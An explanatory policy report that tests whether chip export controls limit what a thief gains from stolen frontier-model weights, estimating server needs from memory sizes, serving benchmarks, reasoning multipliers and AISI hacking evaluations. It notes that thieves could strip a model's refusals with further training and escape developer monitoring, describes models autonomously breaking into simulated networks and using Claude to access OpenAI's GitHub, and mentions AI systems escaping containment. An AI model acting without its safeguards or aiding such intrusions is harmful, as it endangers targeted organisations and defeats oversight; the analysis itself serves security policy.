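# Uses of a stolen frontier AI model that need only a few running copies

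## Why a stolen model is said to need chips as well

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable language models of its day, is for most practical purposes a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, are set during training and determine what output the model gives for any input. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access over the internet. A state or criminal group that copied the file would not need to buy access. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked the needs of AI security for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), and they rated a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important.

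People often argue that model theft is less worrying because a stolen model must run on specialised chips, and the United States restricts the export of those chips to China and some other countries. A thief who is short of chips could therefore get little out of the model. This argument looks strongest for a country that hopes to offer the model to a billion people, and weakest for a group that needs only a few copies running at once.

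### What the thief gets

Training is the slow and expensive part. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time, using thousands of accelerators (specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend line). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, then director of the Meselson Center at the research institute RAND, cited older estimates of $78 million and thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one accelerator working for a year) for OpenAI's GPT-4, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

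Nevo argued for guarding the weights in particular because everything costly about a model goes into them: the computing, the training data and the many refinements of method. Someone who steals the weights gets all of this without paying for it. The thief probably saves more than the training bill, which leaves out talent and infrastructure.

The thief also escapes the developer's control. Developers watch for abuse by customers and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. But they cannot monitor a model that runs on the thief's own machines, and the thief can remove the refusals with a little further training. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards caution.

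The weights file is enough to run a model. People already run open-weight models on their own hardware, using weights that developers have published for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

### What the thief still has to pay for

Inference is running a finished model to produce output. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The chips carry out a long series of multiplications with the weights to produce each new token. A developer can do the work of training once and store the result, but storing results can save at most part of the work of inference.

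A large model's weights also have to fit in the chips' own fast memory, and they are usually too big for one accelerator. The practical unit is therefore the server, a machine that usually holds eight accelerators. A running copy is one full set of weights loaded on hardware. It can serve many sessions at once (a session is one conversation, or one agent working through a task), because the chips can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to many sessions' tokens in the same step. A few running copies might therefore handle as many sessions as a whole office would use.

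A developer that spends *T* on training and *c* on producing each token pays *T* + *cn* for *n* tokens. A thief pays *cn* plus the cost of the theft, and so avoids the cost of training but not the cost of running the model. If anything, *c* is slightly higher for the thief, who has to set up the software that serves the model and may have to work out details of its architecture that the weights do not reveal. Nevo, who mentioned the architecture problem, thought such obstacles "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

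### The deployment-scale argument

From that remaining term comes the argument that chip controls would go on working after a theft. In steps, it runs:

1. The value of a stolen model to the thief grows with the volume of use.
2. A larger volume of use needs more accelerators.
3. Export controls limit how many accelerators the thief can get.
4. So export controls still limit what the thief gains, even after the theft.

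We will call this the deployment-scale argument. Premise 2 is nearly a matter of arithmetic, though better chips and software can reduce the number of accelerators needed for a given volume. Premise 3 depends on how well the controls work, which their advocates and critics dispute. We test Premise 1 in the rest of this report.

Some uses of a stolen model clearly do require many chips. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a country like Russia would make no money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows a possible exception for a model that was not previously on public sale and that offers better performance for its price than any other. A state that wants to use a stolen model to boost its economy probably needs many chips too, because a model is worth more if it helps a thousand firms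 than if it helps ten, and serving a thousand firms takes more chips.

But "grows with" doesn't specify how value grows. Value might rise in proportion to use, without any obvious limit, or it might rise steeply at first and then level off. Someone who wants forty intercepted documents explained gains nothing from the capacity to read forty million. If value levels off before the thief runs out of chips, the controls don't reduce what the thief gains, and the conclusion fails for that use even though premises 2 and 3 are both true.

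Nevo made a related distinction when Rodriguez and Harris raised the objection that a stolen model soon goes out of date. Nevo granted that ageing matters when countries compete over economic progress, but said it hardly matters to someone who wants "to do something terrible" with a model, because the model can still do it after its maker has moved on to a better one. Nevo's point is about time, but it also applies to how much the model is used, since a harm that someone needs to cause only once does not require a mass service.

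### Ord and Nevo on the cost of inference

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument from cost. Ord was writing soon after the release of OpenAI's o1, whose scores on a difficult mathematics test rose with the amount of computing used per question, and amid reports that larger training runs were bringing only modest gains. If training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much inference for each answer, a theft saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improved. The thief still has to pay for the extra inference, which at high volume would cost far more than the training the theft avoided. Ord concludes that the shift towards inference reduces the value of securing weights.

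Ord considers several scenarios, and the conclusion depends on this one. Developers might instead spend the extra inference during training, for example by having one model reason at length and training its successor on the best results. The gains would then be in the successor's weights, where a thief could take them.

The argument also assumes heavy use. Ord's claim about the size of the bill applies only to thieves who mean to use the model "at anything like the scale" of current leading models. A few pages later, in a discussion of laws that regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, Ord considers use on a much smaller scale. Someone might multiply inference by a very large factor, say 100,000, for a small number of important tasks, and on those tasks reach the level of a new tier of model. Ord raises this as a problem for regulators, and notes that many techniques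 stop improving long before such factors. A thief with few tasks could do the same thing, as far as the techniques allow.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that, with the weights in hand, inference usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens and the computing involved is "negligible". This contrasts with the other expert's view that inference costs far more than training. The two views differ partly because Nevo spoke in August 2024, before o1, but mostly because of the volume of use, as some rough sums show.

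At half a cent per 1,000 tokens, or $5 per million, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would buy about 15.6 trillion tokens. A team of 100 analysts who each used a million tokens a day would spend $500 a day and take more than 400 years to spend as much as the training cost. A public service with 700 million weekly users, the minimum that Bengio and colleagues give for the leading AI systems, would spend $5 million a day if each user accounted for only 10,000 tokens a week. It would pass the training cost in about 16 days.

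With Ord's factor of 100, the public service's running costs pass the training cost in under four hours, which is Ord's point. The team of analysts spends $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year, and takes a little over four years to reach the same total. This expense is no longer negligible, but an intelligence agency could still afford it, and for those four years the theft has saved the agency more than it has spent on running the model.

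So the two statements are compatible, and neither settles whether premise 1 holds for a given use. Estimates in dollars are also of limited use, because they assume that the thief can rent or buy accelerators at the market price, which export controls are meant to prevent. With Ord's factor applied, the 100 analysts need ten billion tokens a day, and the relevant figure for a thief under export controls is the number of machines needed to produce them.

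### Small fleets and low-volume uses

In testing premise 1, a small fleet means up to ten servers, or about 80 accelerators. A low-volume use is one whose whole daily demand a small fleet can serve. The limit of ten is a convention, but a fleet of that size is far too small to train a frontier model. If GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train, 80 accelerators of the same kind would need decades. A group with only a small fleet can therefore use a frontier model only if somebody else trained it.

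The chips don't all have to be in one place, either. Ord observes that inference is much easier to spread across sites than training, and if a running copy fits on one server, that server can work without the others.

"Low-volume" refers to the number of tokens a use requires, not its stakes. Whether a use is low-volume can also change over time. If newer models use many more tokens per task, the same work by the same people can require more than ten servers, and better chips or software can bring it back down to ten or fewer.

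### No confirmed theft, and what stands in for one

Premise 1 can't be tested against what thieves have done with stolen models, because there are no known cases to examine. According to Bengio and colleagues, there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025, and no public report up to early December 2026 appears to have changed that.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The best-known leak was of Meta's original Llama in 2023. Nevo did not regard it as a major security event, because Meta was already giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them.

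Several incidents in 2026 were related to weight theft but did not involve stolen weights. In September, outside researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's repository on GitHub, a service for storing code (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). The same month, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Distillation copies some of the original model's abilities, but the weights never leave the developer's machines.

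The clean record may be incomplete, because companies do not always disclose breaches. When an intruder got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023, the company told its staff and board but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The intruder is not believed to have reached any training data or algorithms. KQED noted that no rules requiring public disclosure were in force, though it was writing about a different kind of failure, in which AI systems escaped their containment. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

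The defences are also not strong enough to make theft unlikely. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Level 3 should keep out criminals, but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic treated state attackers with novel methods as beyond what its safeguards could handle (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

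There is no thief to observe, so the evidence has to come from developers, their paying customers, and the criminals and spies who abused ordinary accounts, all of whom used models that had not been stolen. This evidence is useful because generating a token takes the same amount of arithmetic whoever requests it. If records show how many sessions or tokens a real operation used, one can work out how many servers a thief would need for the same operation.

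The substitution introduces errors in both directions. A thief's engineers would probably serve the model less efficiently than its maker does, and so would need more hardware for the same work. But people who abuse a commercial model spend part of their effort getting round its refusals and avoiding notice, which a thief doesn't need to do. The known cases of abuse are also the ones that somebody caught, so they may be larger and clumsier than the typical case.

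## What one server can do with a frontier-size model

The number of servers a recorded operation would need depends on how much memory the model's weights occupy and how many tokens a second a server can process with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't calculate this number directly for those models. The nearest substitutes are large open-weight models, which engineers can run and time on ordinary AI servers.

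Two Chinese models are the most useful. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimate from outside Anthropic that Kimi K3 is in the same size range as its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, and use it as a proxy for them. Moonshot AI conceded in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model is a little weaker than Anthropic's two, but memory use and speed depend on a model's size and structure, not on the quality of its answers.

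### Fitting the weights in memory

Developers often train a model with 16 bits for each parameter and then round most parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, for serving. If every parameter were stored in 4 bits, V4 Pro would take 0.8 terabytes (TB) and Kimi K3 would take 1.4 TB. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips has about 1.1 TB of fast memory, and one with eight of the newer B300s has about 2.3 TB. By these figures, V4 Pro would fit on either server, but Kimi K3 would fit only on the newer one.

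The files that people actually run are somewhat bigger. Both models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which most parameters belong to blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and most other parameters at 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, and NVIDIA keeps the same mix in the version it packages for customers. V4 Pro has 61 layers with 384 experts in each, and the listed dimensions imply about 66 million parameters per expert, so the experts hold roughly 1.55 trillion of the 1.6 trillion. The remainder adds about 0.05 TB. The scaling factors that accompany 4-bit numbers add about as much again, for a total a little under 0.9 TB. (DeepSeek's August release counts 1.7 trillion parameters and may need up to 0.1 TB more.)

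Kimi K3's size differs more from the simple sum, which gives 1.4 TB. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts that Moonshot AI left unrounded, including the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. If those parts take 16 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up about 1.6 TB. Eight B200s, the chips between the H200 and the B300, have about 1.5 TB of memory. They would just hold a 1.4 TB model, but Quilici and colleagues report that Kimi K3 does not fit on them.

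| Eight-chip server | Fast memory | V4 Pro (about 0.9 TB) | Kimi K3 (about 1.6 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.1 TB | fits, 0.2 TB free | needs two servers |
| B200 | 1.5 TB | fits, 0.6 TB free | needs two servers |
| B300 | 2.3 TB | fits, 1.4 TB free | fits, 0.7 TB free |

The H200 row may not describe a single server. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* labels the H200 runs FP8, meaning 8-bit numbers, but eight H200s could not hold the model at 8 bits. Either the label refers to the arithmetic and the experts stay at 4 bits in memory, or the runs used more than one server.

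A stolen closed model might also use more bits per weight. At 8 bits, a model of Kimi K3's size would take 2.8 TB and need two B300 servers or three H200 servers. The thief could round the weights to 4 bits, probably with some loss of quality. Moonshot AI limited that loss in Kimi K3 by simulating the rounding during the later stages of training, whereas a thief would have to round the weights after training.

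The memory requirement means a thief must buy at least one to three servers, however little they want to use the model. With less hardware, the thief can keep part of the weights in a server's ordinary memory, but output then usually becomes very slow. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3, which is far above the minimum and most of a small fleet. That recommendation is for efficiency, though, and a thief with few tasks may accept a higher cost per token.

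### Prefill, decode and batching

A server handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It also stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second stage, called decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the relevant weights and the session's KV cache from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the server can produce the answer.

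SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives an example using GLM-5, another open-weight model. Generating each token requires reading about 21 GB of weights from memory, and eight B200s can read 64 TB a second, so a single session could in theory receive about 3,000 tokens a second. In practice, the chips spend most of their time starting and synchronising thousands of small programs. TileRT, a specialised system that replaces these with one continuously running program, reached 340 tokens a second on eight B200s when serving one request at a time, at 8-bit precision and with prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

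Most operators prefer batching, which uses each fetched weight for many sessions at once. A larger batch produces more tokens in total, but each step takes longer, so each session gets its tokens more slowly. In one configuration tested by InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, a chip processed about 5,900 tokens a second when each user received 25 a second. When each user received 260 a second, it processed about 200.

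In a mixture-of-experts model, batching gives little benefit until the batch is fairly large. V4 Pro sends each token to 6 of the 384 experts in a layer. If eleven sessions are writing at once, they make 66 selections among the 384 experts, and most of the selected experts process a token from only one session. The chips then fetch nearly as many expert weights per token as they would for a single user. With 384 sessions, each expert processes about six tokens at a time, so the chips fetch far fewer expert weights per token.

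The number of sessions also depends on how much memory the weights leave free, because each session needs room for its cache. SemiAnalysis found that V4 Pro left room for about 43 million tokens of cache on eight B300s and 22 million on eight B200s. In the same proportion, eight H200s could hold perhaps six million, less whatever temporary buffers take up. A coding agent's session easily grows past 100,000 tokens. An operator can move some of the cache into the server's ordinary memory, but on the H200 this led to unreasonable delays as the number of users rose.

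### DeepSeek's cluster in 2025

In early 2025, DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its V3 and R1 service. It used servers with eight H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market, and ran prefill and decode on separate groups of servers. On average, each prefill server processed 73,700 input tokens a second, including cache hits, and each decode server generated 14,800 output tokens a second. Over a day, that comes to about 6.4 billion input tokens per prefill server and 1.28 billion output tokens per decode server. Users received roughly 21 tokens a second, so each decode server was handling about 700 sessions at once.

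Later results for models of the same size are higher. CoreWeave (2026), which rents out AI chips, reported 6,496 tokens a second per chip in a July 2026 test of R1 with 16,384 queries running at once. Eight such chips would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, three and a half times DeepSeek's figure.

A thief with one server could not reproduce either result, partly because that server would have to both read and write tokens. If it split its day evenly between the two at DeepSeek's rates, it would read 3.2 billion tokens and write 640 million.

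A lone server would also lose the benefits of DeepSeek's cluster. DeepSeek spread R1's experts across many servers, so each chip held only a few experts and received tokens for them from thousands of sessions. Most fetches of an expert's weights therefore served many users, and most of each chip's memory was free for cache. On a lone server, each fetch would serve fewer users, and each chip would have to hold an eighth of the model, leaving less memory for cache. Both problems would be worse with a model of current size, since R1 has 671 billion parameters, less than half as many as V4 Pro and a quarter as many as Kimi K3.

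### Single servers in 2026

The 2026 benchmarks are closer to a thief's situation because they use bigger models and some run on a single server. They also replay the work of agents, whereas earlier tests sent fixed-length prompts.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, published its agent benchmark in June. To build it, the firm had three open-weight models fix problems in public code repositories and recorded every step, according to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. The sessions run to as many as 200 turns. *AA-AgentPerf* reports an average of 27,000 input tokens per request and a median reply of only about 150 tokens. The test replays these sessions against a server, pausing for about a second in place of each tool call. It doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the server misses a target, then searches between the last pass and the first failure for the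 highest number that works.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) sets out three targets for V4 Pro. The easiest requires that three quarters of requests run at 20 tokens a second or faster and that 95% of replies begin within ten seconds. The other two require 60 and 180 tokens a second, with shorter waits. On the easiest target, NVIDIA reported 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300, a chip it sells in racks of 72 with very fast connections between the chips. (NVIDIA's post with these scores gives the target as 30 tokens a second, but a second NVIDIA post gives 20, as Artificial Analysis does.) The first round also covered B300 servers, but the post with the scores doesn't include a number of agents for them.

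AgentX, the agent test within InferenceX, covers B300s. It replays 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These sessions are heavier than those in AA-AgentPerf. The median request to V4 Pro has 88,000 input tokens and gets a 413-token reply. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* shows how the number of sessions falls as each one gets faster.

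The best figures for Kimi K3 come from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA (2026) submitted results for the GB300 and for its newest chip, Rubin, though the Rubin result is provisional. The counts from the three benchmarks follow.

| Hardware | Model | Sessions at once | Tokens a second per session | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | V4 Pro | about 11 | 20 or more | NVIDIA |
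| 8 B200s | V4 Pro | 196 | not stated | SemiAnalysis |
| 8 B300s | V4 Pro | 384 | not stated | SemiAnalysis |
| B300s, probably 8 | V4 Pro | about 230 | 68 | SemiAnalysis |
| B300s, probably 8 | V4 Pro | about 64 | 128 | SemiAnalysis |
| B300s, probably 8 | V4 Pro | about 4 | 189 | SemiAnalysis |
| 72 GB300s (one rack) | V4 Pro | about 4,140 | 20 or more | NVIDIA |
| 48 GB300s | Kimi K3 | 48 | 56 | NVIDIA |
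| 32 Rubins | Kimi K3 | 1,024 | 50 | NVIDIA |

The type of chip matters more here than the number of chips. Ten H200 servers would run about 110 agents on V4 Pro. One GB300 rack has slightly fewer chips in total and runs about 37 times as many agents.

Part of this gap comes from tuning. NVIDIA prepared the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis prepared the one for the H200 and warned that it might have more room to improve. Quilici and colleagues also report a more favorable result for the H200, which was competitive with the B200 on performance per dollar as long as it served few sessions, as it would for a small group.

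Kimi K3 needs far more hardware per session. The 48 GB300s served one session each, or eight for every eight chips. NVIDIA was comparing the GB300 with its successor and chose results with at least 50 tokens a second per user. A thief who accepted slower replies could probably run many more sessions. But older hardware falls further behind as the model grows. In NVIDIA's own comparison on AgentX, the GB300 processed up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 with V4 Pro, and about 80 times as many with Kimi K3.

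The team of 100 analysts who each use a million tokens a day would need about 25 chips, or about three servers, which is comfortably a low-volume use. This assumes the most demanding case, in which the model writes all 100 million of those tokens. It is based on the measured GB300 rate, at which 48 chips write about 190 million tokens of Kimi K3 output a day.

With Ord's hundredfold increase, the team's ten billion tokens a day would take about 2,500 GB300s, far beyond a small fleet. The same work would take about 90 chips at the Rubin rate, barely more than a small fleet, and eight decode servers at DeepSeek's 2025 rate for its much smaller model. So whether the team's work counts as low-volume depends on the size of the model and the year the chips were made. Analysts can leave long jobs to run overnight, so they could accept slower replies, which would lower the GB300 figure, perhaps by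 a lot.

### Huawei chips and unfamiliar software

Much less is known about Huawei's chips. AgentX and the first round of AA-AgentPerf covered only chips from NVIDIA and AMD. The research group Epoch AI lists 128 GB of memory for the Ascend 950PR, one of two versions of Huawei's flagship chip for 2026. A server with eight of them would have about 1 TB, so V4 Pro would fit with little to spare, and Kimi K3 would need two servers.

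The evidence on speed is older and comes from an earlier chip, the Ascend 910C. DeepSeek found that it delivered 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. If the same ratio applied to the H200's score on V4 Pro, eight 910Cs might run six or seven agents. This is little better than a guess, because the H100 and H200 differ in memory and the earlier test did not use V4 Pro.

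The benchmark figures also depend on software that a thief might not have. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to public serving software that came out of AgentX within months, many of them for particular models. One scheduling change raised V4 Pro's output by 141% but lengthened the wait for the first token. Even good hardware performs badly without such work. Kimi K3 at first ran very slowly on B200s because a technique for guessing several tokens ahead didn't yet work when engineers split the model between groups of chips. On chips of the H200's generation, Kimi K3 still needs custom code that NVIDIA and the maintainers of the public software have not made a priority.

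A stolen closed model could have a design that no public software supports. Nevo's low estimate of the cost of such obstacles is probably still right, but throughput could fall severalfold, which matters more to someone with one server than to someone with a thousand.

Faulty software can also make a model's answers worse without any visible sign. In one test with a 127,500-token prompt, a public serving system retrieved the right item in 2 of 128 tries because it was putting cached results in the wrong places. After engineers fixed this, it succeeded in all 128. A benchmark that measured only speed would not have revealed the fault.

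But the stolen model could help write the software. Moonshot AI reports that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of its team's work optimising the low-level programs that run on the chips. A thief who got the stolen model running slowly could use it for the same work.

### From tokens to finished work

These token counts far exceed what a person can read or write. An intelligence analyst who reads for six hours a day at 250 words a minute and writes 1,500 words of finished prose reads about 120,000 tokens and writes about 2,000. A server that split its day evenly between prefill and decode at DeepSeek's 2025 rates would read as much text as 27,000 such analysts and write as much as 320,000 of them.

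A server that can write as much as 320,000 analysts can't necessarily replace them. If the modest H200 server's eleven agents each wrote 20 tokens a second without a pause, they would produce 19 million tokens a day, the output of 9,500 analysts, but they could work on only eleven things at a time.

The reading figures overstate how much text an agent reads, because it sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If it opens a report at step 10 of a 100-step session, the report counts as input at each of the 90 steps that follow. SemiAnalysis calculates that a cache could in theory supply 99.2% of the median request in its recordings, so nearly all of the input is repeated text. The B300 result at 68 tokens a second per session is about 48 billion tokens a day for eight chips. If the median request is typical, only about 200 million of those are new tokens that the model wrote.

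Most of the written tokens are reasoning, commands to tools, and drafts that the agent later replaces, not finished work. Some sessions also fail, and somebody has to find out which ones. An analyst's 1,500 words are counted after the reasoning, redrafting, and checking for failures are done.

Completed tasks are therefore a better measure. Moonshot AI describes one in which Kimi K3 reproduced published results about the physics of very dense stars. The model cross-checked more than 20 papers, evaluated over 300 versions of the underlying equations, wrote more than 3,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in the published formulas. The task took about two hours, and Moonshot AI estimates that an experienced researcher would typically need one to two weeks.

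Eight GB300s can support eight sessions. If each session completed one such task every two hours, together they would complete 96 a day, equivalent to two to four years of one researcher's work. This is a far smaller claim than 320,000 analysts, but still a lot of work for one server. The estimate is probably too high, because Moonshot AI chose the example to advertise its model, and because the estimate assumes that every attempt succeeds and that somebody can set and check 96 research tasks a day.

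It also assumes that a task occupies a single session, but agents often use several. In another of its examples, an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events, Kimi K3 ran more than 20 subagents at once. At the speed NVIDIA measured, eight GB300s could not have kept up with that one job.

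## How agents and long reasoning raise the compute per task

Kimi K3's gravitational-wave analysis was one job for one user, but it would have overloaded a server. Even a low-volume user, such as a weapons laboratory with only a few questions a day, could keep far more than ten servers busy if a good answer to each question takes hundreds of agents or billions of tokens of reasoning.

Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that reasoning models, agents and automated research have made inference capacity a main determinant of AI progress, and that export controls should therefore cover chips suited to inference as well as training chips. Ord points out that if developers reach a new level of ability by using 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can apply the new model to only 1% as many tasks. A thief whose servers could have handled 100 tasks a day would then be able to handle one.

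### Three multipliers

The multiplier is the number of tokens an operator uses on a task divided by the number one ordinary attempt would take. Operators can raise it in three ways.

Operators of a stolen model can let it reason for longer. It then writes out intermediate steps, checks them and revises its answer, all of which counts as output. They can also run the same task many times and select the best result. This multiplies the tokens by the number of attempts, and choosing between the results takes further compute. Or they can divide the task among many agents working in parallel. Each agent has to read the background material separately, and a lead agent has to read all their reports, so some of the extra tokens go to coordination. At 230 sessions per server, a job divided among 1,000 agents would fill more than four B300 servers running V4 Pro.

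Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the first two methods separately in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. They gave a fairly small model (36 billion parameters) 456 hard programming-contest problems and checked its solutions with automatic tests. Single attempts used about 60,000 tokens each and solved 34% of the problems.

In the sequential version, the model wrote a solution and then judged it eight times. Unless all eight verdicts were favourable, it wrote a new solution in response to one of the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds. This solved 49% of the problems at 160,000 tokens per problem and 55% at about 500,000, beyond which more tokens brought no further improvement. In the parallel version, the model wrote several independent solutions and kept the one with the most favourable verdicts, which solved 45% at 160,000 tokens. Combining the two methods, with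 16 parallel threads of up to 16 rounds each, solved 61% at an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem.

The full system therefore used about 127 times as many tokens as a single attempt. The first eightfold increase raised the success rate by 21 percentage points, and the remaining fifteenfold increase raised it by only six.

The evidence for dividing a task among agents is more mixed. In *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of models that write programs along with proofs that they work, splitting the job into subgoals beat a single sequential agent with Google's Gemini 3 but did worse with GPT-5 and two Claude models. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a study of small open models that operate a computer, separating planning from action lowered accuracy. Generating more candidate plans recovered some of the loss, but a single agent was more accurate and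 used far fewer tokens.

The three methods can also be combined. Reasoning eight times as long, in 16 attempts, with 20 agents on each attempt, would multiply the compute per task by about 2,500.

### From multipliers to servers

The size of the fleet follows from a short formula:

*servers = tasks per day × tokens per task × multiplier ÷ tokens per server per day*

Suppose a group has 100 tasks a day and each ordinarily takes a million output tokens. One of DeepSeek's decode servers in 2025 produced 1.28 billion output tokens a day, so the workload would take about 8% of one server. Multiplying the compute per task by 1,000 would raise this to 78 servers, nearly eight times the ten-server limit for a small fleet. Ten servers can support a multiplier of at most 128.

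DeepSeek's server was running a much smaller model than today's best. With Kimi K3 on GB300s, 100 million tokens a day takes about three servers, so a multiplier of a little over three would occupy all ten servers. On Rubin chips, the largest possible multiplier would be about 90. The objection's arithmetic is therefore right, because no small fleet can apply a thousandfold multiplier to 100 such tasks a day.

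But the thief can keep the large multiplier for a few important tasks, as in Ord's example of a 100,000-fold increase. If five of the 100 tasks get the thousandfold multiplier, the total is about 5.1 billion tokens a day, which takes four servers at DeepSeek's rate. Ten servers could handle 12 such tasks among the 100. With Kimi K3 on GB300s, ten servers would have room for only one such task every four or five days after the ordinary work.

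The result also depends on what the multiplier applies to. A thousand times the tokens in a short answer may be fewer than a coding agent uses in one ordinary session, so the number of tokens that hard tasks have taken is a safer guide.

### What hard tasks have taken

OpenAI's o3 gave an early demonstration of very large multipliers on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. According to Ord, o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. Because these are different models, part of the increase may come from o3 needing more computing for each token. Even if all of it came from extra tokens, and an ordinary answer to a puzzle took 5,000 tokens, o3 would use 50 million, which is only 4% of a day's output from DeepSeek's server.

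*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a later study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), directly measured how models' success rate on self-contained hacking exercises changed with the number of tokens they used. Models could use up to 50 million tokens per exercise, and software condensed the earlier history when it grew too long. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. For about 8% of the exercises, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Yet the average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and every run cost less than $60.

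These totals include input tokens, most of which are repeated history, so they take a server much less work than the same number of newly written tokens. Eight B300s running V4 Pro process about 48 billion tokens of similar agent traffic a day, enough for 960 runs a day at AISI's limit.

AISI's larger tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into from end to end. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It finished the range three times, completed 22 steps on average, and was still making progress at the token limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten attempts. According to AISI's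 *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range with a limit below 30 million tokens.

If a model succeeds in three attempts out of ten, each success takes at most about 333 million tokens. At the B300 rate, that is about ten minutes of one server's full capacity. The agent would take much longer, because it can't use a whole server's capacity at once.

In December 2026, two OpenAI models solved a harder cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026) gives the median cost of a solution as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

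Token prices convert these costs into rough token counts. CloudZero lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens. If AISI used those prices, $429 would buy either 8.6 million output tokens or 429 million cached input tokens. That output is about a quarter of what eight GB300s running Kimi K3 generate in a day, and that input is less than 1% of what eight B300s running V4 Pro process in a day.

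These runs probably understate the cost of attacking a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and a setup error gave them a further head start. But at least one result from outside a simulation was cheap. AISI describes a frontier model finding a real five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. The whole project, which compared several models, used less than £1,000 in tokens.

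AISI compared the time skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. A task that takes a skilled person one minute took an agent thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task took millions. AISI estimates that a week's work would take billions.

The last figure may be too high. AISI's fitted curve has an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so 40 times as much human work takes at most 40 times as many tokens. If a one-hour task took five million tokens, a 40-hour week of work would take at most 200 million.

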